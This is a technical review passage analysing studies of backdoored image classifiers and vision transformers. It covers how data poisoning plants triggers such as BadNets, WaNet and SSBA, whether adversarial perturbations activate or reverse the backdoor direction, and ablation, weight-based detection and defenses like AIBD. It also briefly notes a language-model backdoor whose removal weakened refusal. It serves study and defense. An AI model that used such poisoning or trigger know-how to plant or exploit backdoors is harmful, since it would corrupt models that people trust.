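This example again uses a fully collapsed network, whose ten classes are single points a distance d apart. In it, this network extracts all the features, and every triggered image reaches the target class. If 40% of the adversarial examples also reach it, their average distance from the triggered images is 0.6d. Adversarial examples from a clean network would be spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. If the two networks' errors were unrelated, x̃ and x̃′ would share a class one time in nine, so their average distance would be 8d/9, or 0.89d. D_trigger would then be about two-thirds of D_benign simply because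 of how often the labels coincide.

The measured ratios on CIFAR-10 are lower, from 0.34 to 0.51. In this idealised network, labels alone would produce such ratios only if about 54–70% of adversarial examples reached the target class. The extra closeness might come from a shared mechanism. It could also arise because comparing two networks inflates D_benign, or because real features don't collapse to single points as they do in the idealised network. Niu and colleagues could have narrowed this down by reporting distances separately for adversarial examples that reached the target class and those that reached other classes. If the second group was also unusually close to the triggered images, a shared label couldn't be the reason.

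A distance combines the differences in all features into one number, so even a fair comparison of distances would not show which neurons changed. To support the claim about a shared subset, a researcher would list the neurons that the trigger changes most and those that the perturbations change most, then compare the overlap with chance. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, which has 512 channels, two unrelated lists of 50 channels each would have about five in common.

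Niu and colleagues speculate that an adversarial search on a backdoored network tends to find and activate "backdoor neurons", because doing so is an effective way to change the label. The term comes from earlier work on removing backdoors and refers to neurons that poisoning makes responsive to the trigger. The explanation is plausible, but none of their evidence tests it directly. Their theorem about the similarity of perturbations and triggers concerns a linear classifier, which has no hidden neurons. Their defenses, AFT and PUD, retrain the network on adversarial examples and so change far more than a small group of neurons.

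Some of the networks they used to compare defenses would have been suitable for a test. One of the rival defenses, adversarial neuron pruning, perturbs the weights to choose which neurons to remove. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR of the WaNet backdoor from 99.5% to 0.6% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. Another method, fine-pruning, left the ASR at 99.4%, as Nguyen and Tran's own pruning test would suggest. So it seems possible to disable even this backdoor by removing the right neurons.

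An ablation test could therefore use the pruned WaNet network to classify the original network's adversarial examples, with a randomly pruned network as the control. If the examples that had reached the target class returned to their original labels, while those that had reached other classes mostly kept their wrong labels, this would suggest that the target-class errors depend on the removed neurons. Niu and colleagues report the pruned network's accuracy and its ASR on triggered images, but not its predictions on these adversarial examples.

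## Adversarial examples and the backdoor direction in vision transformers

Niu and colleagues compared features in one late layer, where two images can have similar features just because they share a label. Karayalçin and colleagues measured, layer by layer, how closely each adversarial perturbation moved the activations of backdoored vision transformers along the backdoor direction. This is the most direct test so far of whether the two attacks use the same activations. In some networks, the perturbations that reached the target class moved the activations strongly along the backdoor direction from the middle layers onwards, but in others, perturbations reached the target class without doing so.

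### Tokens and the class token

A vision transformer represents each patch of the picture as a token, a list of several hundred numbers with its own residual stream. The class token, usually written [CLS], also has a residual stream. Each block first passes information between tokens through attention, then processes each token separately. The final layer computes the class scores from the class token alone.

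Information about a trigger therefore starts in the patch tokens and affects the label only after attention copies it to the class token. When this happens depends on the trigger, which matters for interpreting the adversarial results.

### Whether the direction controls the backdoor

Karayalçin and colleagues checked that the backdoor direction controls the response to the trigger before using it to study adversarial examples. Across 33 networks, adding this direction to all tokens of clean images raised the ASR to 93.7% on average.

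The layer at which steering began to work depended on the trigger. With BadNets, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but steering the class token alone worked only in the last few. With WaNet, steering all tokens worked from a few layers in, and steering the class token alone worked from around the middle. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to how the network can detect each trigger. WaNet, SSBA and BPP leave slight traces across the whole image, so the network can detect them in each token separately, while a fixed patch requires a detector that depends on position.

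Ablation, which removes the direction from the weights, reduced the mean ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. In most networks the ASR fell below 1%. The main exception was Blended on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. More than half of the triggered images there still reached the target class, so one direction evidently does not account for the whole mechanism of this backdoor.

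The overall accuracy hides a side effect. Karayalçin and colleagues also measured how many real images of the target class each network recognised. These are the results for CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Trigger | ASR before ablation | ASR after | Triggered images correctly classified after | Real target-class images recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 91% → 70% |
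| Blended | 99.5% | 53.9% | 22.8% | 92% → 81% |
| WaNet | 75.8% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 75% → 14% |
| SSBA | 98.0% | 0.1% | 73.6% | 89% → 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 73% → 38% |
| TrojanNN | 99.7% | 0.0% | 55.7% | 90% → 0% |

After ablation, the TrojanNN network correctly classified none of the images that really belonged to the target class, and the WaNet network only 14%. An ASR of zero is weaker evidence when a network has almost stopped predicting the target class, so accuracy on triggered images is better evidence. The BadNets network correctly classified 80.7% of triggered images after ablation, close to its 81.8% accuracy on clean images. Ablation had removed the trigger's influence, and the network could still use the rest of the image.

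The side effect was much smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. At a poisoning rate of 10%, ablation reduced the ASR of an SSBA backdoor from 99.3% to 0.1%, while recognition of real target images fell only from 94% to 90%. So the direction is fairly specific to the trigger in some networks but not all.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models. The direction associated with a trigger overlapped with directions that make a model refuse harmful requests, so removing it also weakened refusal. The paper's remedy is to identify the refusal directions first and preserve them when editing the weights. In an image classifier, the corresponding step would be to protect the directions the network uses to recognise real images of the target class.

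### Measuring the adversarial displacements

For the adversarial test, Karayalçin and colleagues ran five steps of untargeted PGD on clean images, with ε = 8/255. They recorded the class the network assigned to each perturbed image and the displacement of the image's class token at each layer. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each displacement and the backdoor direction at the same layer, and averaged the similarities separately for images classified as the target class and for all others.

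The table gives the averages at a poisoning rate of 10%, with 3,200 images per network. Layer 6 is about halfway through the network and layer 11 is the last one reported.

| Dataset and trigger | Images reaching the target class | Layer 6 cosine, these images | Layer 6 cosine, other images | Layer 11 cosine, images reaching the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BPP | 1,327 (41%) | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
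| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 243 (8%) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 128 (4%) | 0.68 | −0.13 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100, TrojanNN | 22 (0.7%) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, Blended | 7 (0.2%) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100, SSBA | 2 (0.1%) | −0.16 | −0.31 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | 0 | – | 0.00 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSBA | 2,224 (70%) | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet | 146 (5%) | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
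| Tiny-ImageNet, TrojanNN | 100 (3%) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Two unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero, so a cosine of 0.80 is very high. A displacement whose cosine with the backdoor direction is 0.80 has 64% of its squared length along that direction, compared with 0.25% for a cosine of 0.05.

The alignment appears abruptly between layers 5 and 6. In the BPP network, the average for images that reached the target class rose from 0.22 to 0.80, while the average for other images rose only from 0.15 to 0.23. In the CIFAR-100 WaNet network, the average for images that reached the target class rose from 0.08 to 0.68. This fits the steering results, in which WaNet's direction also becomes effective in the class token in the middle layers.

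The alignment also depends on the poisoning rate. For SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet, the layer 6 cosine for images that reached the target class was −0.07 at 1% poisoning, 0.30 at 5% and 0.81 at 10%. For WaNet on the same dataset, it was 0.20 at 1%, 0.70 at 5% and 0.63 at 10%. A network can therefore have a backdoor that adversarial perturbations barely activate, and more poisoned examples may make the same kind of backdoor easier for PGD to find.

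### Reaching the target class without the backdoor direction

In convolutional networks, untargeted attacks reached the target class more often than any other class, which suggested that they used the backdoor. The transformer results show that a preference for the target class and use of the backdoor direction can occur separately.

CIFAR-10, the dataset that Niu and colleagues used most, shows this best. If PGD spread its results evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would receive about 11% of the images. In all six transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues attacked at a poisoning rate of 10%, the target class received more than this, from 16% with SSBA to 38% with WaNet. Yet in four of the six networks, the images that reached the target class were no better aligned with the backdoor direction at layer 8 than the others:

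| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | Images reaching the target class | Layer 8 cosine, these images | Layer 8 cosine, other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 1,203 (38%) | 0.23 | −0.16 |
| BPP | 656 (21%) | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| BadNets | 628 (20%) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Blended | 623 (19%) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| TrojanNN | 571 (18%) | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SSBA | 509 (16%) | −0.30 | −0.31 |

The WaNet network assigned the most perturbed images to the target class, but their displacements aligned weakly and very unevenly with the trigger's. The cosine averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.51, and half of the images had a cosine below 0.17. Some of these perturbations probably used the backdoor direction, while many others reached the target class in another way. Predicted labels alone would suggest a stronger overlap in this network than in the BPP network, where fewer images reached the target class but their displacements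 aligned much better with the trigger's.

Some perturbations must also have moved well along the backdoor direction without producing the target class. Among the images in the Tiny-ImageNet SSBA network that did not reach the target class, the average cosine at layer 6 was 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The shift may have been too small, or evidence for another class may have been stronger. Karayalçin and colleagues report cosines but not the lengths of the shifts, so it is hard to tell which.

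Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for the target class is largely limited to datasets with few classes. On CIFAR-100, an even spread of the 3,200 images over the 99 wrong classes would put about 32 in each. The target class received 243 in the BadNets network, but they note that other classes received similar shares. In the Blended, SSBA and Input-Aware networks, the target class received fewer than ten.

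The convolutional experiments left open whether attacks reach the target class simply because poisoning makes it the largest class, and these low counts help answer that. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, 500 per class. Relabelling a random tenth of them would give the target class about 5,450 images and each other class about 450. If size alone attracted adversarial examples, a class twelve times as large as any other should have received far more than seven images out of 3,200. However, the extra images all carried a trigger, and the transformers may have learned to treat them as a separate case, so a large class of ordinary images could still attract more errors.

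### Could the shared label explain the alignment?

The target-class effect appears in these results at the end of the network. On CIFAR-10, images that reached the target class had layer 11 cosines between 0.27 and 0.43 in the BadNets, Blended, SSBA and TrojanNN networks, but no extra alignment at layer 8. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the late rise for BadNets mostly to the shared label, and the same explanation would fit the other three.

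The values for BPP and WaNet on CIFAR-100 are much higher and begin much earlier. A shared label does not guarantee such alignment between displacements. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, more than a thousand images reached the target class, but their average cosine was still 0.23 at layer 11. The high cosines on CIFAR-100 therefore need a further explanation, and the backdoor is the obvious candidate.

Still, the comparison is between networks trained on different data. Within a single network, the backdoor direction at layer 6 might partly represent the target class, whether the evidence for that class is the trigger or ordinary features. A perturbation that imitated ordinary features of the class could then align with it too. The best check would be to compare the backdoor direction with the difference between real images of the target class and other images at layer 6. If the cosine between the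 two were low, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.80 with the backdoor direction would have to be using something specific to the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues did not include this comparison in their adversarial tests.

A second check would be to examine the other classes that many adversarial examples were classified as. If the perturbations that led to such a class also shared a direction from the middle layers onwards, then early agreement would be normal for any class that adversarial examples often reach and would not require a planted trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also suggest looking for these shared directions, but because they might reveal non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network classify ordinary images but that small perturbations can easily change.

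### Why faint triggers show more overlap

The difference between triggers matches Karayalçin and colleagues' expectation that PGD exploits faint triggers more readily because it can imitate them within ε. When BPP reduces 256 colour levels to 32, each value moves by at most about 4 levels, well within the limit of 8. Reducing them to 8 would move some values by 18, so even for BPP the explanation depends on how many colour levels the trigger keeps.

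SSBA is harder to reconcile with this account. Its pattern is faint in every network, but at a poisoning rate of 10%, 70% of adversarial examples reached the target class on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.1% did on CIFAR-100. At the lower poisoning rates, only 4% did on Tiny-ImageNet. Being able to imitate the trigger within ε may be necessary for adversarial examples to reach the target class, but it clearly isn't enough.

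The overlap may also depend on how the network detects the trigger. If the network detects a faint trigger in each token separately, a perturbation can activate that detector in many patches at once, and each activation may move the prediction closer to the target class. PGD has far fewer places to act on a detector for a patch in one corner. Both this explanation and the one based on ε predict more overlap for WaNet and BPP than for BadNets. Testing a very faint patch that stays within the ε limit could separate them, as could attacking the same BadNets network with progressively larger values of ε. If the limit explains the difference, alignment should appear once the perturbation can reproduce the patch.

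PGD also runs for only five steps, and any wrong class counts as success. In a network with 100 or 200 classes, many nearby errors are unrelated to the backdoor, and PGD may reach one of those before it activates the trigger detector. The experiment measures which weaknesses an ordinary attack tends to use, so a low cosine doesn't rule out a small perturbation that would activate the backdoor.

### Why the evidence for patch triggers is weaker

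The low cosine for BadNets at layer 6 does not rule out that adversarial perturbations activate its backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues measured only the class token because the activations of all tokens together have too many dimensions to analyse easily. At layer 6, halfway through the network, most of the information about the patch was probably still in the patch tokens, since steering the class token in BadNets networks had worked only in the last few layers. A perturbation could have activated the patch detector in those patch tokens without leaving any sign of it in the class token.

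Later layers are more informative because by then the trigger acts through the class token. In the CIFAR-100 BadNets network, the average cosine for images that reached the target class was 0.07 at layer 9, 0.10 at layer 10 and 0.29 at layer 11. If the perturbations had activated the patch detector as strongly as the patch does, their effect on the class token should have closely resembled the trigger's by the last layer. In an idealised network with 100 classes, the shared label alone could give a last-layer cosine of 0.71, as calculated earlier. The measured 0.29 is far lower, so most of these examples probably reached the target class in another way, though they may still have activated the detector weakly.

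One could settle this by calculating the backdoor direction separately for the tokens under the patch and checking whether the adversarial perturbation shifts those tokens along it. This would also show whether PGD activates the detector at the patch's usual position or elsewhere in the image.

The limitation matters less for SSBA on CIFAR-10. The backdoor direction moves to the class token fairly early, yet the 509 adversarial examples that reached the target class had an average cosine of −0.30 at layer 8, almost the same as those that didn't. Since both groups share the negative sign, it probably reflects a general effect of PGD noise. There is good reason to think that the perturbations in this network worked through a different mechanism than the trigger.

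### The missing ablation test

Even a very high cosine similarity does not establish whether the perturbation needs the backdoor direction, as example C in the toy network showed. Testing this requires removing the direction and rerunning the same adversarial examples.

Karayalçin and colleagues computed adversarial examples and altered the weights of the same kinds of network, but they used the altered weights only to classify clean and triggered images. Their evidence is therefore causal for the trigger but only correlational for adversarial examples.

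The best network to test first would be the SSBA network on Tiny-ImageNet, poisoned at 10%. On this network, 2,224 adversarial examples reached the target class, and their displacements align strongly with the backdoor direction. Ablating that direction nearly eliminated the network's response to the trigger but barely affected its recognition of real target images. If ablation returned most of the 2,224 examples to their original class while most of the other 976 kept their wrong classes, the target-class errors would depend on the backdoor direction. If the 2,224 examples kept the target class, the direction would be a by-product of the attack or only one of several causes. The control would be to remove a random direction instead.

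The same test would be much harder to interpret for WaNet on CIFAR-100. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the altered network correctly classified only 14% of real images from the target class, so adversarial examples might no longer be classified as the target simply because the network now rarely predicts that class. Before using this network, a researcher would need a direction that excludes what the network uses to recognise the target class.

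Karayalçin and colleagues also ran PGD on images that already contained the trigger, and found that it tended to push the activations back against the backdoor direction. This doesn't test whether adversarial perturbations activate the backdoor mechanism, because the trigger has already activated it before the attack begins.

### Finding the backdoor in the weights

All these measurements require triggered images, which a defender usually doesn't have. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) proposes a weight edit called OrthoPurify for models that combine an image encoder with a language model, and presents it as a precaution for users who don't know whether their model has a backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues worked on the step before removal, detecting the backdoor and its target class using only the weights of an image classifier.

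Their detector relies on the residual stream. The final layer stores a list of weights cᵢ for each class i, and the class score rises when the class token moves along cᵢ. Since each block adds to what is already there, an early block that writes along cᵢ can raise the score of class i almost directly. Early layers normally process edges, textures and other simple features, so a strong link from them to one class is suspicious. For each class, the detector computes

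sᵢ = Σₗ 𝟙[ |cᵢᵀ Wₗ| > t ]

Here Wₗ is an output weight matrix in one of the first n layers, and the score counts the entries of cᵢᵀWₗ whose size exceeds a threshold t. The detector then measures how far the highest score stands out from the rest:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

where σ is the standard deviation of all scores except the highest. A value above 3 marks the network as backdoored and the top class as its likely target. The calculation needs no images and takes about a minute per network.

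WaNet and BPP were easy to detect. For WaNet, the correct class stood out for many choices of n and t. SSBA was often borderline, and the detector failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. The adversarial results showed a similar split. Perturbations followed the backdoor directions of WaNet and BPP on CIFAR-100, followed SSBA's only in some networks, and showed little sign of following those of patch triggers.

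A short route from early layers to the target class could explain both patterns. It would leave a trace in the weights and give PGD an efficient way to change the label by activating simple features across the image. But it would also make the target-class effect harder to rule out, because the backdoor direction could include part of the class's own direction cᵢ well before the last layer. Measuring the cosine between the backdoor direction and cᵢ at layer 6 would show how much of the adversarial alignment this overlap could explain.

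The detector is fast, but its use as a defense is limited. It misses the visible patches that attackers can apply most easily to real objects. A user without a known backdoored network for comparison would also have to choose n and t in advance. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker who controls the whole training process could avoid leaving the trace in the early weights.

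## Adversarial perturbation of images that carry the trigger

An attack on a clean image can show whether a perturbation switches the backdoor on. Researchers can also attack an image that already carries the trigger, which the network assigns to the backdoor's target class. An untargeted attack then has to make the network predict any other class. If the perturbation does this by switching the backdoor off, the network might classify the original object correctly again.

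Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial perturbation often changes the predicted label of a triggered image to its original class. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six backdoors (BadNets, Blended, SIG, WaNet, TrojanNN and Input-Aware), each at a poisoning rate of 10%. They then ran PGD on clean and triggered training images until the predicted label changed. In every network, at least 40% of the triggered images changed to their original class. If the new labels were spread evenly over the nine available classes, the figure would be about 11%.

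PGD also needed more steps to change the label of a triggered image than that of a clean one. Yin and colleagues show the step counts only as histograms, which extend to about 12 steps for some backdoors and beyond 20 for WaNet. With the step size of 1/255 that they use in their defense, k steps change each colour value by at most k levels, so the count roughly measures how far the image lies from the nearest other class.

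They think the extra steps are needed because poisoning ties the trigger so strongly to the target class that triggered images become easy examples for the network. As for the original class, they speculate that a successful perturbation lets the image escape the "backdoor neurons", so the network relies on the rest of the picture. They did not measure which neurons changed. Their t-SNE plot shows the triggered images in one cluster before the attack and spread out by original class afterwards, but late features tend to follow the predicted label anyway.

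### A defense that counts attack steps

Yin and colleagues turned both observations into a defense called AIBD. It is meant for someone who has to train a network on data that may be poisoned, without knowing which images carry a trigger or how many do. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, which also plants the backdoor.
2. Run PGD on every training image, and record the number of steps k and the label that the attack produces.
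3. Rank the images by a weighted version of k, and treat the top share q as suspect.
4. Give each suspect image its adversarial label and retrain the network.
5. Start with q at 20% and lower it by two percentage points at a time, until accuracy is close to that of the first network.

The weighted count is (1 − sigmoid(g)) · k, where g is the gradient of the loss at the image and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The paper's formula treats the gradient as a single number, although it has one entry per pixel value. If g is the gradient's size, a triggered image with k = 12 and g near 0 scores about 6, while a clean image with k = 4 and g = 1 scores about 1.1. The weighting raises the ratio between them from 3 to more than 5.

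Step 5 uses accuracy because the defender can't measure the ASR without knowing the trigger. If q is too high, many clean images are among the suspects. Their adversarial labels are almost all wrong, so accuracy falls early in retraining. If q is too low, accuracy stays high, but enough triggered images keep the target label to preserve the backdoor. The defender chooses the largest q at which accuracy stays high.

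On CIFAR-10, AIBD lowered the average ASR of the six backdoors from 99.7% to 0.3%, while average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.0%. On the GTSRB traffic signs, the ASR fell from 99.6% to 0.1% with almost no loss of accuracy. Across five of the CIFAR-10 backdoors, the ranking correctly flagged 98.4% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 10%, that is about 4,900 of 5,000 triggered images and some 600 clean ones.

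These results support the observation about step counts much more than the one about original classes. When Yin and colleagues gave the suspected images random labels instead of adversarial ones, the average ASR was still only 1.3%, and accuracy was 83.2%. Nearly all of the defense's effect comes from finding the triggered images and breaking their link to the target class, and the adversarial labels add a modest improvement.

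The defense was weakest at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the network learns the trigger less well and triggered images are harder to tell from clean ones. Yin and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the usual random cropping or flipping of training images, because augmentation would hinder the backdoors. They did not test an attacker who knows about the step count and designs a trigger that affects the label less strongly.

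### The same attack on vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the attack on their backdoored transformers and also measured the activations, which Yin and colleagues had not done. They ran 15 steps of PGD on triggered test images, three times as many as on clean images, with the same limit ε. They again compared the class token's displacement with the backdoor direction, but this time measured the displacement from the triggered image. A negative cosine therefore means that the perturbation moves the activations in a direction that opposes the trigger's effect.

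The table gives results at a poisoning rate of 10%, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix, with 3,200 images per network.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: original class returned | CIFAR-100: original class returned | CIFAR-100 layer 11 cosine, these images | CIFAR-100 layer 11 cosine, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 68% | 32% | −0.82 | −0.70 |
| Blended | 65% | 22% | −0.92 | −0.92 |
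| WaNet | 60% | 26% | −0.82 | −0.76 |
| SSBA | 71% | 26% | −0.93 | −0.91 |
| BPP | 47% | 21% | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Input-Aware | – | 21% | −0.82 | −0.74 |
| TrojanNN | 30% | 5% | −0.66 | −0.19 |

If images were spread evenly across the classes, about 1% would return to their original class on CIFAR-100, so every network is well above an even spread on both datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, where an even spread would give 0.5%, the rates were 16% for WaNet, 9% for SSBA and 5% for TrojanNN. Karayalçin and colleagues describe the tendency as somewhat weaker than the one Yin and colleagues reported, but on CIFAR-10, which both groups used, five of the six transformers exceed 40%. The lower rates on the other datasets are probably due more to the number of classes than to the change of architecture.

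The TrojanNN figure for CIFAR-100 is doubtful because it is 48% in the paper's main text but 5% (156 of 3,200 images) in the appendix. The main text and appendix agree for Blended and WaNet. The upper end of the paper's overall range of 20–50% comes from TrojanNN. Without that trigger, the CIFAR-100 rates range from 18% to 33% across the three poisoning rates.

The trigger may not have changed the predicted class of some BadNets and WaNet images. At a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-100, each of these networks classified about 19% of the triggered images correctly before any adversarial attack, and Karayalçin and colleagues do not say that they excluded these images. This can't explain the results for Blended, SSBA and BPP. Those networks classified at most 1.7% of triggered images correctly before the attack, yet PGD returned 21–25% to their original class.

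### Reversing the backdoor or leaving the target class

Karayalçin and colleagues interpret the negative cosines as evidence that PGD has to reverse the backdoor feature inside the network, which they say explains the extra steps. But any successful untargeted attack on a triggered image has to lower the target class's score relative to some other class. Close to the output, the backdoor direction is largely an increase in that score, so a negative cosine is expected there regardless of how the perturbation works.

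In the toy network, the triggered cat has the features (2, 0, 3), which give a cat score of 2 and an airplane score of 3. One perturbation might lower the trigger feature h3 from 3 to 1, and another might lower the ordinary airplane feature h2 from 0 to −2. Both reduce the airplane score to 1 and restore the label "cat". In feature space, the cosine with the backdoor direction is −1 for the first perturbation and 0 for the second. The cosine computed from class scores is −1 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them.

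In a fully collapsed network with 100 classes, moving from the target class to any other would give a last-layer cosine of −0.71, equal in size and opposite in sign to the target-class effect for perturbations that enter the class. Most of the measured values are more negative, but this is not conclusive. An untargeted attack can lower the target score without moving the image all the way to another class's usual position, and its displacement could then oppose the backdoor direction more directly.

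Comparing images that returned to their original class with those that didn't also helps little. Except for TrojanNN, the cosines are about equally negative in both groups. If reversing the backdoor were enough to restore the original class, the images that returned should have more negative cosines. However, an attack could reverse the backdoor and still move the image to a third class if its noise also damaged the evidence for the original object.

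The evidence for a real reversal is better in earlier layers. In the CIFAR-100 BPP network, the average cosine for triggered images that did not return to their original class fell from −0.22 at layer 5 to −0.76 at layer 6. For clean images that PGD moved into the target class, the cosine jumped in the opposite direction between the same two layers.

The evidence is stronger for the Blended network on CIFAR-10. When PGD moved clean images into the target class, the average cosine at layer 9 was only 0.01. When PGD started from triggered images, the average was −0.94 for those that returned to their original class and −0.91 for the rest. Moving an image into or out of the target class therefore doesn't automatically produce a large cosine there. The perturbations of triggered images seem to have undone something the trigger had added.

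An attack may deactivate a backdoor in images that carry the trigger even if it doesn't activate the backdoor in clean images. This is plausible for a trigger such as Blended. A perturbation has to add enough of the overlay within the limit ε to activate the detector, but it may only have to disrupt part of an existing overlay to deactivate it.

Running the same 15-step attack on real images of the target class, without a trigger, would help distinguish between the two interpretations. If those displacements also had cosines near −0.9 with the backdoor direction, the negative values would reflect only movement out of the class. If the cosines stayed near zero in the middle layers while those for triggered images were strongly negative, PGD would be reversing something specific to the trigger. CIFAR-10 would suit this test because it has 1,000 test images per class. Adding random noise of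 the same size to triggered images would show how much of the reversal comes from merely blurring the trigger.

To interpret the step counts, researchers would also need to compare triggered images with real target-class images that the network classifies just as confidently. A network may classify triggered images more confidently than most clean ones, and a confident prediction generally takes more steps to overturn, regardless of what produced it. If the triggered images still took more steps, confidence alone couldn't explain the difference.

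### Why the original class comes back

Under either reading, the return of the original class shows that evidence about the original object survives the trigger. In the toy network, the trigger leaves the cat feature h1 at 2 but gives "airplane" a higher score, so anything that lowers the airplane score below 2 brings back "cat". If the trigger had erased h1 instead, the network would not favour "cat" over the other remaining classes once the airplane score fell, and the original class would return about as often as if predictions were spread evenly across those classes.

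Ablation supports the same conclusion and suggests that PGD understates how much evidence for the original object survives. In the CIFAR-100 SSBA network at a 5% poisoning rate, the network classified 74% of triggered images correctly after ablation, whereas PGD returned only 25% to their original class. Unlike ablation, PGD adds noise to the whole image, and its loss rewards any departure from the target class, so it may weaken the evidence for the original object or strengthen a third class.

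The surviving evidence is more informative about the trigger than about the perturbation. The original class often has the second-highest score on a triggered image, so it can become the prediction again whenever the target class's score drops, whether PGD suppressed the backdoor feature or ordinary features of the target class.

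## Targeted attacks that act as alternative triggers

An untargeted attack counts any wrong class as a success, so it can miss a backdoor that a small perturbation could have activated. A targeted attack aims for the backdoor's target class. Some researchers call a successful targeted perturbation an alternative trigger, meaning that it differs from the original trigger but activates the same backdoor.

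There is good evidence that many changes besides the planted trigger can make a backdoored network classify images as its target class. There is much weaker evidence that small adversarial perturbations do so by activating the same internal mechanism as the trigger.

### Patches that replace the planted trigger

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, showed that someone who has a backdoored network, but neither its trigger nor its training data, can make patches that work as well as the trigger. They looked for these patches in adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial examples look like noise to a person, so the researchers first smoothed the network. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise δ to many copies of the image x, cleans each copy with a noise-removing network D, and outputs the class that the original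 network f chooses most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(D(x + δ)) = c )

A change must survive the noise to affect g, so adversarial examples for g contain larger and more coherent patterns. Sun and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on g with large perturbations and looked for dense areas of unusual colour. They cropped out such an area, or filled a square with its main colour, and pasted the resulting 30 × 30 pixel patch onto other images.

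They poisoned ImageNet networks using one of three methods, BadNets, HTBA or CLBD. The last two leave the labels of the poisoned images correct. The table shows how often each kind of patch produced the target class in five-class networks. MESA is an earlier method that generates possible triggers automatically. The random crops come from the same adversarial examples as the hand-picked patches.

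| Poisoning method | Original trigger | Best hand-picked patch | MESA | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.6% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 11.0% |
| HTBA | 74.6% | 82.3% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| CLBD | 59.0% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 18.0% |

The best patch also beat the original trigger in three networks with two classes, but many of the other patches did worse than the trigger. In a workshop version of the paper, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021) show eight patches for the five-class HTBA network, with success rates from 36% to 82%. Only one of them beat the trigger.

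An alternative patch does not have to look like the trigger. In one network, a black-and-white trigger worked on 75.8% of images, and two noisy patches that look nothing like it worked on 88.6% and 83.0%.

Sun and colleagues also tried their method on clean networks. On ImageNet, the patches caused errors on at most 8% of images, usually 1–2%. The results were less clear on TrojAI, a public benchmark of clean and backdoored networks, where patches caused errors on 21–42% of images in two clean networks. But these figures count any error, which is easier to cause than an error that produces one chosen class. In a user study on TrojAI, patches made by five volunteers succeeded on 97% of images in backdoored networks and 6% in clean ones. Sun and colleagues concede that an attacker can compute an adversarial patch for virtually any undefended network. They call the difference a matter of degree,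 because poisoning makes effective patches much easier to find.

The researchers did not measure activations, but their training method gives a clue to the mechanism. For BadNets and HTBA, they took AlexNet, an early convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. Poisoning therefore couldn't create a new trigger detector in the hidden layers. It could only make the last layer associate existing features, such as an area of saturated red, with the target class. Any patch with enough of those features should then act as a trigger. This fits Sun and colleagues' observation that when they varied the trigger's colour, similar colours usually appeared in the adversarial examples.

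So the trigger and the alternative patches probably activate some of the same features in these networks. But the patches are large and visible, and a person selected them. A perturbation limited to 8 levels per colour value might work differently.

### Small perturbations aimed at the target class

Abad and colleagues looked for alternative triggers within such limits. They planted BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors in ResNet-18 and in VGG-19, an older convolutional network with 19 layers. They trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, and the target was always class 0. The table shows how often targeted PGD reached that class in the ResNet-18 networks.

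| Dataset | Limit ε | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98.18% | 96.99% | 99.07% | 22.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 99.89% | 99.67% | 100.0% | 93.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.19% | 72.90% | 83.05% | 7.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32/255 | 98.37% | 95.48% | 99.17% | 82.09% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8/255 | 34.49% | 91.50% | 50.56% | 10.70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 32/255 | 93.20% | 98.08% | 96.36% | 68.80% |

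Abad and colleagues did not treat these rates as proof that the perturbations use the backdoor, so they designed a second, feature-guided search to make the network predict the target class and also move the activations along the backdoor direction.

The guided search also succeeded often, with rates of 92–100% on CIFAR-10 and 63–98% on Tiny-ImageNet for ResNet-18. The perturbation limit is given as 32/255 in the main text but 8/255 in the appendix. The larger value is more likely because, according to the appendix, the search did poorly on Input-Aware networks at small limits, yet it reached 92% on one of them in the main results.

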